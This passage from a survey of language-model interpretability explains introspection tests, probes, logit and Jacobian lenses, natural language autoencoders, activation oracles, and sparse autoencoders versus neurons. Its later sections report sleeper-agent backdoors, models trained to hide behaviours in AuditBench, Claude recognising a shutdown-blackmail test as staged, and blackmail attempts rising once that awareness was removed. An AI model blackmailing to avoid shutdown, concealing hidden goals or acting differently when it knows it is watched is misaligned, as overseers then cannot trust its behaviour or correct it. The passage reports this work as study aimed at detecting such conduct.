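Part of the effect may be that the model becomes more likely to answer yes to strange questions. At one of the settings where detection worked well, Qwen also answered yes 29% of the time when asked whether it felt as though it had hands. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports a similar pattern. Injection hardly changed answers to questions with an obvious answer, but it sometimes changed answers to confusing questions more than answers to questions about introspection.

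Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, tested whether models were detecting injections specifically, or anything unusual. They told the model in its prompt that it was obsessed with some topic, and left its activations alone. Llama 3.1 70B, which had passed a version of the original test, often reported these trials as injections too. When they added a third option, that someone had manipulated the text, its answers were close to chance. They conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularity could explain the original results. Lindsey had also suggested anomaly detection as a possible mechanism.

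Fine-tuning also affects the answers. According to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), the pretrained version of Google's Gemma 3 27B claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. An OLMo model could tell the difference only after preference training. Suppressing the activation pattern behind refusals raised the fine-tuned Gemma's detection rate from 10.8% to 63.8% and its rate of false claims from 0% to 7.3%. A low detection rate can therefore partly reflect a trained tendency to deny inner states.

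Two stricter tests reached opposite results. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, kept the text fixed and injected a concept at one of ten marked tokens, or at none. The model had to give the label of the affected token or answer "none". Three open models found the right token 44% to 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for a random guess. Ferrara (2026), in *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, altered several kinds of component in eight open models and asked the models whether anything had changed. No model did better than chance across 78,000 measurements.

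The choice of conditions probably explains much of the difference. Zou and colleagues tuned the layer and strength for each model and kept the 300 concepts that had worked best in earlier runs. Ferrara tried a wider range of alterations, most without such tuning. Small models may therefore be able to report some well-chosen changes without a general ability to report on their activations.

Ferrara also found that the activations contained the information needed to report the alterations. A small classifier that read the activations could tell altered runs from unaltered ones with 75% accuracy in one model and 96% in another. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes a similar gap for injected "pain" states. These states changed a model's behaviour and remained readable in its activations, but the model reported them no more often than the controls, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage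 points. A state that a model does not mention may therefore still be present and affecting its output, so researchers also read activations directly, including with tools that turn them into text.

### Why outputs leave several mechanisms open

A model of LaMDA's size that always adds three-digit numbers correctly might have memorised every answer. There are a million pairs of such numbers, counting those with leading zeros, and each sum takes 11 bits, so a table of the sums would need 11 million bits. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the model has room for about 45,000 such tables.

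If the model also adds ten-digit numbers reliably, it can't have stored a complete table of sums, because there are 10²⁰ pairs and it can hold only about 5 × 10¹¹ bits. We can therefore reject that explanation using only the model's outputs and a rough limit on its capacity, without looking inside it.

Researchers cannot determine from a model's answers alone which method of addition it uses. It might work from right to left and carry digits, as children learn to do, or it might estimate the size of the sum and work out the last digit separately. Two correct methods give the same answer to every question, so asking more questions would not distinguish them. Mistakes or response times might favour one method, but other methods could produce the same pattern. The model's own explanation may also be wrong. When researchers asked Claude how it had added two numbers, it described carrying the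 one, but their trace of its computation showed a different method.

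## Reading a model's internal states

While LaMDA processes the ten tokens of "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of", its residual stream contains about 5.2 million values (10 tokens × 64 layers × 8,192 numbers). Anyone who runs an open model can record these values exactly, but the recordings don't show what the values represent. Researchers have several ways to interpret them, each based on a different assumption. A probe tests for one property that a person has chosen in advance. A lens describes a vector from the middle layers using the model's own vocabulary, on the assumption that this vocabulary is good enough. Newer methods use another language model to describe the values in words, which can cover almost anything but can also produce false descriptions.

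### Probes

A *probe* is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from a model's activations. To find out whether a model represents grammatical number, a researcher runs it on a few thousand sentences, records one noun's vector h from each at some layer, and labels the noun singular or plural. A training program then looks for the weights w and the constant b that make

P(plural) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

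fit the labels as closely as possible. The language model's own parameters stay fixed. With w = (2, −1) and b = 0, a noun with the vector (1.5, 1) gets a probability of 0.88 and one with (0, 1) gets 0.27. If the probe is also right about nouns in new sentences, the layer contains information about number. The classifiers that detected Ferrara's alterations, in the previous section, were probes of this general kind.

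In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning looked in BERT's vectors for parse trees, the diagrams that show which words in a sentence depend on which. In "The keys to the cabinet rust", for example, "rust" stands next to "cabinet" but is linked to "keys" in the tree. They trained a matrix so that when two words' vectors were multiplied by it, the squared distance between the results matched the number of steps between the words in the tree. They could then use these distances to recover most of the links in new sentences, even though BERT had learned from raw text without any parse trees.

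A high score can also have a less interesting cause. The probe learns from labelled examples too, so it may pick up the property itself and use the activations only to tell which word it has been given. Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a check for this in the same year, the *control task*. Every word gets a random label that never changes, so that "keys" might always be class 3 and "cabinet" class 1. The language model cannot have learned these labels, and a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. Barez and colleagues give the resulting measure as

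selectivity = accuracy on the real property − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose two probes for parts of speech both score 95%. One is linear and gets 65% on the random labels, while the other is a deeper network and gets 90%. Their selectivities are 30 and 5 points, so the deeper probe's 95% is much weaker evidence about the language model. Barez and colleagues recommend simple probes for this reason. They also cite Sutter and colleagues (2025), who showed that a complex enough mapping can "find" a chosen algorithm even in a network with random parameters.

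A probe can be very crude if it only needs to detect something. Barez and colleagues describe a 2024 test by MacDiarmid and colleagues on "sleeper agents", models that researchers had trained to behave well unless a trigger appeared, such as the year 2024 in the prompt. For the probe's direction, MacDiarmid and colleagues used the difference between the model's average activations on prompts where the assistant answers yes to "Are you doing something dangerous?" and on prompts where it answers no. The probe ranked triggered inputs above ordinary ones over 99% of the time, though none of the prompts used to build it contained the trigger or the harmful behaviour. MacDiarmid and colleagues thought this worked because the two kinds of input lay so far apart that many directions would have separated them. Triggered behaviour that changes the activations less might be much harder to detect.

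### The logit lens

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. The *logit lens*, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, needs no labels. It takes W_U, the matrix that normally turns the final vector into logits, and applies it to the vector after an earlier layer ℓ:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(h_ℓ)),

where norm is the model's usual rescaling. The result is the prediction the model would make if all the remaining layers added nothing.

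Suppose vectors have two entries and there are only three tokens. The tokens' directions are (2, 0) for "Paris", (1, 0) for "Lyon" and (0, 2) for "the". Each token's logit is the dot product of the vector with that token's direction. With invented vectors and no rescaling, a reading at the last word of the Eiffel Tower sentence might look like this.

| After layer | Vector | Paris | Lyon | the |
|---|---|---|---|---|
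| 20 | (0.5, 1) | 0.23 | 0.14 | 0.63 |
| 40 | (1, 1) | 0.42 | 0.16 | 0.42 |
| 64 | (3, 1) | 0.94 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

At layer 20, the reading shows little more than that a common word could come next. By layer 40, "Paris" scores as high as the common word, and the last row shows the model's actual prediction. The internal scores for footballers' clubs in Walters and colleagues' study can be interpreted in the same way.

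The lens relies on a direction meaning the same thing at every layer. This is roughly true near the last layer, because few layers remain to add to the vector. In earlier layers, the readings often make no sense.

### The Jacobian lens

Anthropic's interpretability researchers published a correction for this in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, which came out on 6 July with an announcement, Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026). Their method measures how a change in a middle layer carries through to the last one. If raising the third entry at layer 30 by 0.01 raises the fifth entry at the last layer by 0.02, the derivative of the fifth entry with respect to the third is 2. The table of these derivatives for every pair of entries is called a Jacobian. It differs from text to text, because the later layers treat the same vector differently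 in different contexts, so the researchers averaged it:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t over 1,000 prompts, all positions t and all positions t′ from t onwards,

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U · norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ)).

Averaging preserves a vector's general effect on what the model is likely to write, now or later in the text, and reduces the weight of effects specific to one sentence. If J_ℓ leaves vectors unchanged, the formula is the same as the logit lens.

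Suppose an early layer of the toy model above stores the two entries of its vector in reverse order, and J_ℓ swaps them back. For the vector (0.2, 3), the logit lens computes logits of 0.4 for "Paris", 0.2 for "Lyon" and 6 for "the", so its top token is "the". The Jacobian lens first swaps the entries to get (3, 0.2), then gives "Paris" a probability of 0.95.

An older alternative, the *tuned lens*, also fits a linear map to each layer, but trains it to match the model's final output. The researchers found that it often showed the final answer at layers where the model was still working on an intermediate step. Their own lens showed the intermediate steps. For example, they gave Claude Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =", which is solved by computing 21, then 42, then 49. Claude wrote only 49. With layers numbered from 0 to 100, none of the three numbers appeared in the lens's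 output in roughly the first third. At the last token, 21 reached the top of the list around layer 71, 42 followed about eight layers later, and 49 replaced it only in the final layers.

The lens assigns one direction to each token in the vocabulary. The paper defines the *J-space* as the set of vectors one can build by adding positive amounts of a few of these directions, usually no more than 25. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the main model studied, about 25 directions were active at a time between layers 38 and 92, and they never accounted for more than 10% of the variation in the activations. The researchers compare this small part of the activations to the "global workspace" in neuroscience, a theory that information becomes conscious when a shared store makes it available to many brain processes at once. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences. The outside commentaries by Dehaene,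 Naccache and colleagues include a replication of some of the findings on an open-weight model.

### How the workspace paper tested causation

To find out whether Claude used what the lens showed, the researchers changed the activations. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude answers 8, and "spider" appears in the middle layers although neither the prompt nor the answer contains the word. The researchers measured how much of the "spider" and "ant" directions the activation contained and exchanged the two amounts:

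h ← h + V(σ(c) − c),

where V holds the two directions, c the two amounts, and σ swaps them. If c was (3, 0.5), it becomes (0.5, 3), and everything else in the activation stays as it was. Claude's top answer changed from 8 to 6.

Across 50 questions with one unspoken step, these swaps produced the matching new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% in the smaller Haiku 4.5. Swapping the animals took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the numbers. If the "ant" direction simply had some "6" mixed into it, both swaps should take effect at the same depth.

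The researchers also tested whether any direction that encodes "spider" would have worked as well. They built a probe for each unspoken concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. They then split each probe into a part inside the J-space and the remainder. The part inside the J-space usually explained only 10% to 15% of the probe's variance. The table gives the results for 90 questions.

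| What the researchers swapped | Answer changed to match |
|---|---|
| The two lens directions | 60% |
| The part of the probe inside the J-space | 61% |
| The remainder | 28% |
| The remainder, with the J-space part held at its original values | 6% |

So the small part produced most of the effect, and much of the remainder's effect seems to have passed through it. This is stronger evidence than the readings, because the lens is built from effects on output and should track what Claude says in any case.

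Other tests gave less clear results. One swapped a country, month, animal or number for another in prompts that asked different things about it, such as the capital or language of France. The swap produced the correct answer for the new concept in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. It worked best for countries and worst for number words. Failures were concentrated where the original concept was only weakly present in the reading. This could mean that Claude handles small numbers outside the J-space or that the lens has the wrong directions for them.

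Removing the ten strongest lens directions at every position, across a wide band of layers, reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero. It barely affected accuracy on multiple-choice questions and sentiment judgments. On school mathematics, accuracy fell much less when Claude wrote out its steps than when it answered directly, as one would expect if written steps store some of the information that the activations would otherwise have to hold.

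The lens has no direction for a concept that takes several tokens to name. "Prompt injection", an attempt to hijack a model with hidden instructions, shows up as two separate words. A list such as "spider, legs, eight" also doesn't show how its items are related. Some readings make no sense to anyone. The researchers don't know whether the first third of the model has nothing to read or the lens fails there.

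In October, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) refined the method in *Circuits Updates*, having observed that some positions contribute very noisy derivatives to the average. Their J++ lens sorts each layer's activations into clusters, calculates a Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readings. The result is still one matrix per layer. In tests they describe as preliminary, it picked up intermediate steps more reliably than the original lens.

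### Natural language autoencoders

A sentence can express relations that a list of tokens cannot. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained two copies of a language model to put activations into sentences and back. One copy, the verbaliser, receives an activation h in place of a token and writes a description z of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, sees only the description and has to rebuild the activation. Training lowers the average rebuilding error,

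L = average of ‖h − R(z)‖²,

where R(z) is the reconstructor's output. The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to a smaller error.

Nothing in this error requires the description to be readable, and in some early runs the text degenerated while the error kept falling. So both copies first practise on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. To measure progress, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the fraction of variance explained,

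FVE = 1 − L / (average squared distance of activations from their mean).

An FVE of 0 means the reconstruction is no better than always guessing the average activation, and an FVE of 1 means it is perfect. Initial training on summaries gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the full training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. Paraphrasing the descriptions, reordering their points or translating them into French lowered the FVE only a little, so the two copies had probably not developed a private code.

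A description can allow accurate rebuilding without being true, so the team also ran five tests with known answers, such as whether a grader could work out a user's occupation from the description. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models, but sometimes only slightly. On a classification test, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%. These tests show improvement during training, but they don't show that the method finds anything new, because a model that only read the original text would probably do well on all five.

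In one case study, an early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in another language. In one conversation where it replied in Russian, the descriptions of its internal states mentioned Russian long before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka" in the user's message. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected faulty training data and found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language.

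The team also tested a description by editing it. When a user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number but a line of code in the system prompt rewarded even ones, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The description of its activation at the end of that line did mention the reward. The team changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the description, rebuilt an activation from each version, and added the difference to the model's activation. This made odd answers more common than adding a random vector did. However, the model's behaviour in this setting was sensitive to small details of the prompt.

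### The unspoken signs of a test

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves differently because it recognises them. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle is about to shut it down, and that it could use his affair to blackmail him. In one run, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail Kyle, and its written reasoning never mentioned a test. But a description of its activations included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

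To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each of Claude's transcripts and flagged the transcript if any description referred to a test. They flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those 10, Claude never wrote that it was being tested.

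No one can check these percentages against what Claude really believed, so the team tested whether they moved as expected when conditions changed. Rewriting the prompts of eleven evaluations to look more realistic lowered the percentages or left them the same. Adding a vector associated with being tested raised them in all six evaluations the team tried, and subtracting it lowered them. The percentages are useful for comparisons but not as measures of how sure Claude was. On the blackmail test, the method detected awareness less often than it appeared in Claude's own text, apparently because 50 tokens were too few to include the place where it came up.

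*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tested whether such awareness changes behaviour. In the same scenario, it removed the lens directions for words such as "fake", "fictional" and "benchmark" from Sonnet 4.5. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the scenario was a test fell from 71% to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. Recognising the test was therefore one reason the model had not attempted blackmail, but it still declined to do so in over 90% of runs after the removal.

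### What the descriptions get wrong

The descriptions contain many false details, and further training did not make false claims rarer. For example, the description of a text about Korean historical records named a chronicle that the text never mentioned. The descriptions were right more often about broad themes than about names or quotations, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were also right more often. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could check claims about the text but not claims about Claude's reasoning, which matter most to an auditor.

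A verbaliser may also guess the surrounding text from an activation and then describe that text, in which case an auditor would learn nothing beyond what is in the transcript. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports evidence that this is not the full explanation. The experiment used three copies of one model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word. The same text produced three different descriptions, so something other than the text must have contributed. But a description that depends on the activation can still include the describing model's own additions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) concludes that explanations in its tests drew on the describing model's processing rather than the processing of the model being described.

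The computation required also limits the method. Applying it to Google's Gemma 3 27B took a day and a half of training on 16 high-end graphics processors. Describing each activation then takes about 500 tokens, so covering every token in a transcript becomes impractical beyond about 10,000 tokens.

### Activation oracles

An *activation oracle* answers questions instead of writing a general description. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, fine-tuned language models to accept another model's activations as part of a prompt. Each activation v goes in at a placeholder token, scaled to the length of the vector already there:

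h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

The training set of about a million examples contained questions about a model's hidden instructions, yes-or-no questions such as whether a review is positive, and exercises in predicting the words just before or after the activation.

Karvonen and colleagues then tried the oracles on models that other researchers had trained to keep secrets. In one test, a model gave hints about a word it would never say. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading activations. On a task with hidden side instructions, it scored 59% against 52%. It matched or beat every other method, including clever prompting, on three of four tasks.

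Oracles have been harder to use outside such tests. According to *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, the released oracles for Qwen3 models often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and confidently made up details when pressed. Many apparent successes were what the paper calls *text inversion*, where the oracle reconstructs nearby words and answers from them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that rewording a question could raise or lower their own oracles' scores by 10%. A question also suggests an answer. An oracle asked whether a model thinks its user is Russian can guess from the question, whereas a description that mentions Russian unprompted was produced without that hint. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) proposes training on better conversations and using activations from several layers at once, but predicts that the largest gains will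 come from a better basic training task, which nobody has found yet.

The broadest practical test so far, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), gave mixed results. The researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B to each have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring Russia's interests, and not to admit it. An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then tried to discover each version's behaviour. It succeeded in 35.5% of runs using only ordinary conversation.

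Oracles were one of the two best tools that used the model's internals, and they beat conversation alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. The logit lens helped little on any type of model. On the models trained most thoroughly against confessing, tools that used the internals lowered the success rate by nearly four percentage points on average. Tools that had another language model write varied prompts for the target reached success rates of 52% to 58% without access to activations. In one version of the model with a hidden scepticism about AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, 14 with an oracle, and 15 with the better prompting tools.

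Sheshadri and colleagues found that agents often failed to turn good evidence into the right hypothesis, or followed false leads from a noisy tool. A more skilled auditor than Haiku 4.5 might therefore learn more from the same oracle.

### Readable information that the model does not use

Probes, lenses and descriptions can all find information that does not affect the model's answer. For example, a layer might contain information about whether a noun is singular or plural only because an earlier layer used it and nothing has erased it since.

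One way to find out is to delete what the probe reads and run the rest of the model:

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w.

For the noun with the vector (1.5, 1) and the probe direction (2, −1), this gives (0.7, 1.4), and the probe now returns 0.5. If the model then writes "the keys is", it was using the deleted information. If it still writes "the keys are", the result is less conclusive, because other positions or directions may hold a copy. The deletion may also damage other information.

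In one of the Claude experiments, the same readable fact mattered for some tasks and not for others. Sonnet 4.5 was given a passage in Spanish, and "Spanish" appeared in the lens readings whatever the task. The researchers then swapped the "Spanish" direction for "French" across the question. When asked to name the language, Claude now answered French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. Across eight passages, the language was about equally easy to read in every task, but the swap reliably changed the answers only to the direct questions.

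A lens reading can also be empty because the model holds the information in a form the lens cannot read. When Claude continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke its own lines at about the right place, which requires keeping track of their length. Yet no numbers appeared in the lens readings, and swapping number directions did not move the line breaks. Numbers appeared only when someone asked how long a line was.

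## Whether neurons or learned features are the right units

A probe or a lens describes a few directions in a model's activations. To explain a whole computation, researchers need to divide the model into parts they can understand one at a time. The obvious parts are neurons, each of which adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream. If every neuron represented one thing, researchers could label them all and use the labels to follow a computation.

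### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

*Zoom In* (2020), by Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and four colleagues, gives the best-known evidence against this. It describes a neuron in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier, that *fires* (has a high activation) for cat faces and for the fronts of cars. A neuron that responds to several unrelated things is called *polysemantic*.

Neurons in language models looked even harder to interpret. In 2023, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started used one language model to explain the neurons of another. By the project's most lenient measure, about 1.7% of the neurons were interpretable.

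### Storing more features than dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) studied one possible explanation in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A network may need to represent more properties of its input, or *features*, than it has neurons. In *superposition*, features share neurons, which causes little interference if most features are absent most of the time.

Their toy network squeezes a list of feature values x into a shorter vector h and then tries to recover the list:

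h = Wx, x̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b), loss = Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x̂ᵢ)².

ReLU turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the others alone, and Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

Three features can share two dimensions if their directions are 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). Let each feature be either 0 or 1, with equal importance and b = 0. To recover a feature, the network takes the dot product of h with that feature's direction.

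| Features present | Stored vector h | Before ReLU | Recovered | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First only | (1, 0) | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |
| First and second | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 | 0.5 |
| All three | (0, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 3 |

When only one feature is present, the network reconstructs it perfectly because ReLU removes the interference. Errors appear only when features occur together. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the others, the average error is 1.5p² + 1.5p³. The network could instead give the first two features a dimension each and always guess p for the third, with an average error of p(1 − p). Sharing dimensions gives a much smaller error at p = 0.1 (0.017 against 0.09) but a larger one at p = 0.5 (0.56 against 0.25). The errors are equal at p = 1/3.

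Elhage and colleagues trained such networks and found a similarly abrupt switch, which they called a phase change. The stored features formed regular shapes, including triangles, pentagons and tetrahedrons. The number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, so larger spaces have room for far more features.

In the example, the first number of h is positive for one feature and negative for two others. On its own, it would seem to mix unrelated things, although the network stores them in an orderly way. But the toy networks were tiny, and *Toy Models of Superposition* says it is "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

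Superposition is also only one possible cause of polysemantic neurons, as the LessWrong post *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* explains. In a space with two neurons, two features could lie along the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1). Both neurons would then respond to both features, but this wouldn't be superposition, because there are only as many features as dimensions and the features don't interfere.

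### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is the cause, researchers have to find the feature directions before they can study them. A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, is a second network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector x as a sum of a few of them:

f = ReLU(W_e(x − b) + c),
x̂ = W_d f + b,
loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ.

The encoder W_e calculates how strongly each feature is present, and each column of the decoder W_d is one feature's direction. The vectors b and c are learned offsets. The first part of the loss measures how badly the SAE rebuilds x. The second part penalizes the total strength of the features, and λ sets the size of this penalty. The columns of W_d must keep a fixed length, or training could shrink the penalty by making the strengths tiny and the directions very long.

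With the three directions above and no offsets, the vector (3, 0) can be written as 3 times the first direction, or as 4 times the first plus 1 times each of the others. Both rebuild the vector exactly, but if λ is 0.1 their penalties are 0.3 and 0.6, so training moves towards the one that uses a single feature. The penalty also makes the loss slightly lower at a strength of 2.95 than at 3, so this kind of SAE tends to underestimate how strongly features are present.

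Real dictionaries are much larger. For example, *Sparse Autoencoder for Qwen 3.5 9B*, a published SAE, turns 4,096 activations from one layer into the strengths of 16,384 features. Nobody chooses the features in advance. After training, a person or another language model tries to name each feature by looking at the texts on which it is strongest.

In October 2023, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity*, which applied the method to a transformer with one layer and 512 neurons. They found thousands of features, including ones for Arabic script and DNA sequences. A person rated how well an interpretation fitted each feature or neuron, on a scale up to 14. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

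Researchers then scaled the method up quickly. In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues trained SAEs with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. One feature was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and on pictures of it, even though the SAE had been trained only on text. When the researchers held that feature at ten times its usual maximum, Claude described itself as the bridge. Two months later, Olah wrote in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread that a year earlier he would have called superposition the field's most important open problem, and that researchers had since made very significant progress on it.

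### Faults in the dictionaries

About 65% of the 34 million features were *dead*, meaning they never activated on a large sample of text, which left around 12 million. Once a feature's ReLU outputs zero for every text, small changes to its parameters no longer affect the loss, so training no longer adjusts them.

A feature can also *split* into several in a larger dictionary. In the 2023 study, a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits, while a larger one had three. The number of features depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose, so it is a poor estimate of how many concepts the model has.

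*Absorption* is harder to notice. A dictionary might have a feature for words that start with S and another for the word "short". Both apply to "short", and if both have strength 1 and their directions are perpendicular, the penalty for using them together is 2λ. The SAE can reduce the penalty to 1.41λ by pointing the "short" feature in the combined direction and leaving the S feature off. The S feature then looks like a reliable detector but has unexplained gaps. Chanin and colleagues found such gaps in 2024 when they studied features for first letters. A safety monitor built on a feature with these gaps could miss exactly the cases for which the dictionary has a more specific feature.

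Two dictionaries can also differ when only the random numbers used to start training change. Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the same layer of Llama 3 8B from different starting points, shared only about 30% of their features. Barez and colleagues list this instability among the method's known problems, along with duplicated features.

A dictionary can produce readable features without having found the model's own units. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) reports that SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations even for networks with random parameters. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which standard statistics found responses to human emotions in a dead fish. The Golden Gate experiment is stronger evidence because it showed that the direction affects what Claude writes,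 though many directions that no dictionary contains would also affect it.

Researchers still use SAEs widely. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring models' features, lists dictionaries for Gemma 4, Qwen 3.5 and Olmo 3. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026, Der, Kamath and Thompson describe SAEs as valuable for studying worrying behaviour but unwieldy. Even a short transcript can produce thousands of feature activations, many of them about syntax or particular words.

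Researchers tried averaging the residual stream over a whole turn of conversation before applying a sparse autoencoder (SAE). In one test, an assistant wrongly answered that 95 is the highest number below 100 without a 9 in it. The ordinary SAE's strongest features were about digits and arithmetic, while the strongest feature from the averaged version was about wrong answers to number puzzles. A Claude model judging the results preferred the averaged features as descriptions of a turn 77% of the time. But the averaged features were worse for picking the right turn out of ten, with 74% accuracy against 95% for the ordinary features, because averaging loses information about specific words.

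### The return to neurons

Neurons have an advantage over a learned dictionary because they are already part of the model, so studying them adds no reconstruction error. In November 2025, the research organisation Transluce published evidence that neurons could also be efficient units. The work later appeared as *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers looked for the components that caused particular answers and found that they needed about as few neurons as SAE features. Roughly 100 neurons, out of the hundreds of thousands in such a model, were enough to control its choice of a verb to agree with the subject, though agreement is one of the simplest things a language model does.

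The dispute became public in October 2026, when Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, withdrew his earlier interpretation of the classic examples. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that superposition was the wrong explanation for InceptionV1 and that most neurons in modern language models are legible.

On this account, the cat-and-car neuron detects V shapes. The evidence, as described in Gao Yunyi's (2026) Chinese-language report on the essay, is that foxes' pointed faces, jets of flame and the spray from a fireboat also activate the neuron, while round shapes push its activation the other way. This is a better explanation than "cats and cars" because it covers images that no one would have predicted from the old label.

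*Zoom In* had also described information about cars spreading into a group of "dog" neurons. Cammarata's team now thinks that these neurons detect objects that face the camera and have matching sides. Earlier researchers had relied on synthetic images made to activate a neuron as strongly as possible. Because the training photographs included so many dogs, these images tended to look like dogs whatever the neuron detected. Cammarata adds that no later neuron reads out the supposedly hidden car information and that, to his knowledge, nobody has published a second circuit of this kind.

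Gao then modernized the network's architecture, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Gao also reports cutting one layer of InceptionV1 from 480 neurons to 10 and retraining the network. If a shortage of neurons caused unrelated features to share them, these ten should have been unreadable. They stayed readable and became broader, with one neuron for curves and loops replacing ten curve detectors. This counts against superposition in that layer. It is weaker evidence about language models, because they have to represent many rare things, and in the toy model sharing was worthwhile because features were rare.

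### The audit of Qwen3-32B

Modern feed-forward layers are gated, like LaMDA's, so a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. If the W₂ side in the earlier LaMDA example were −2 instead of 2, the activation would be −5.99, and the neuron would subtract its output vector from the residual stream instead of adding it. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) point out in *GLUScope* that the two sides have four possible combinations of signs, which sometimes do different things, so a researcher who groups them together could mistake a neuron's two clear functions for a single confused one.

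Cammarata therefore counts a neuron's positive and negative activations, its *poles*, separately. He estimates that about 90% of poles have one main function, 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% are not yet understood.

These percentages depend on how broadly one defines a job. One neuron activates strongly on text about the Titanic and weakly on text about other voyages and steam engines. Cammarata counts such cases as one job with offshoots and says that the exact number depends on where one sets the threshold. He calls the process that produces them *recursive generalization*. For example, a neuron that first detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

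This explanation needs a test that it could fail, because a person can connect almost any two things with enough intermediate steps. If the explanation is correct, "diy" should appear before "do it yourself" during training. Cammarata reports watching neurons develop this way and finding the pattern wherever he looked, but he selected these examples.

### What Goodfire's tests measure

A more systematic study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, including Cammarata, 2026), followed on 10 November. It examined Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model.

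They first tested how many activations matter. For each token, they set the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen experts to zero, and the loss rose by 2.9%. Under Kaplan and colleagues' scaling law, cutting a model's parameters by about 30% would raise the loss by roughly the same amount. So the model relies mostly on the strong activations, but the weak ones also contribute to its predictions.

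This test measures concentration rather than whether people can understand what a neuron responds to, since a neuron could fire rarely and strongly for reasons that nobody understands. The baseline is also fairly easy to beat, because removing small numbers from a sum usually does less damage than removing large ones.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether a neuron does one thing by tracing what caused each strong activation and which later neurons used the result. They grouped similar traces into *modes*. Most neurons had a single mode, or one with far more causal effect than the rest. One neuron for Colorado also had a rare mode for "tornado". Tracing causes is a better test than asking whether the texts seem related, since a neuron with one function can respond to texts that look quite different. Tigges and colleagues still accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

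AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Another model then used a description to predict whether the neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternatives were random text.

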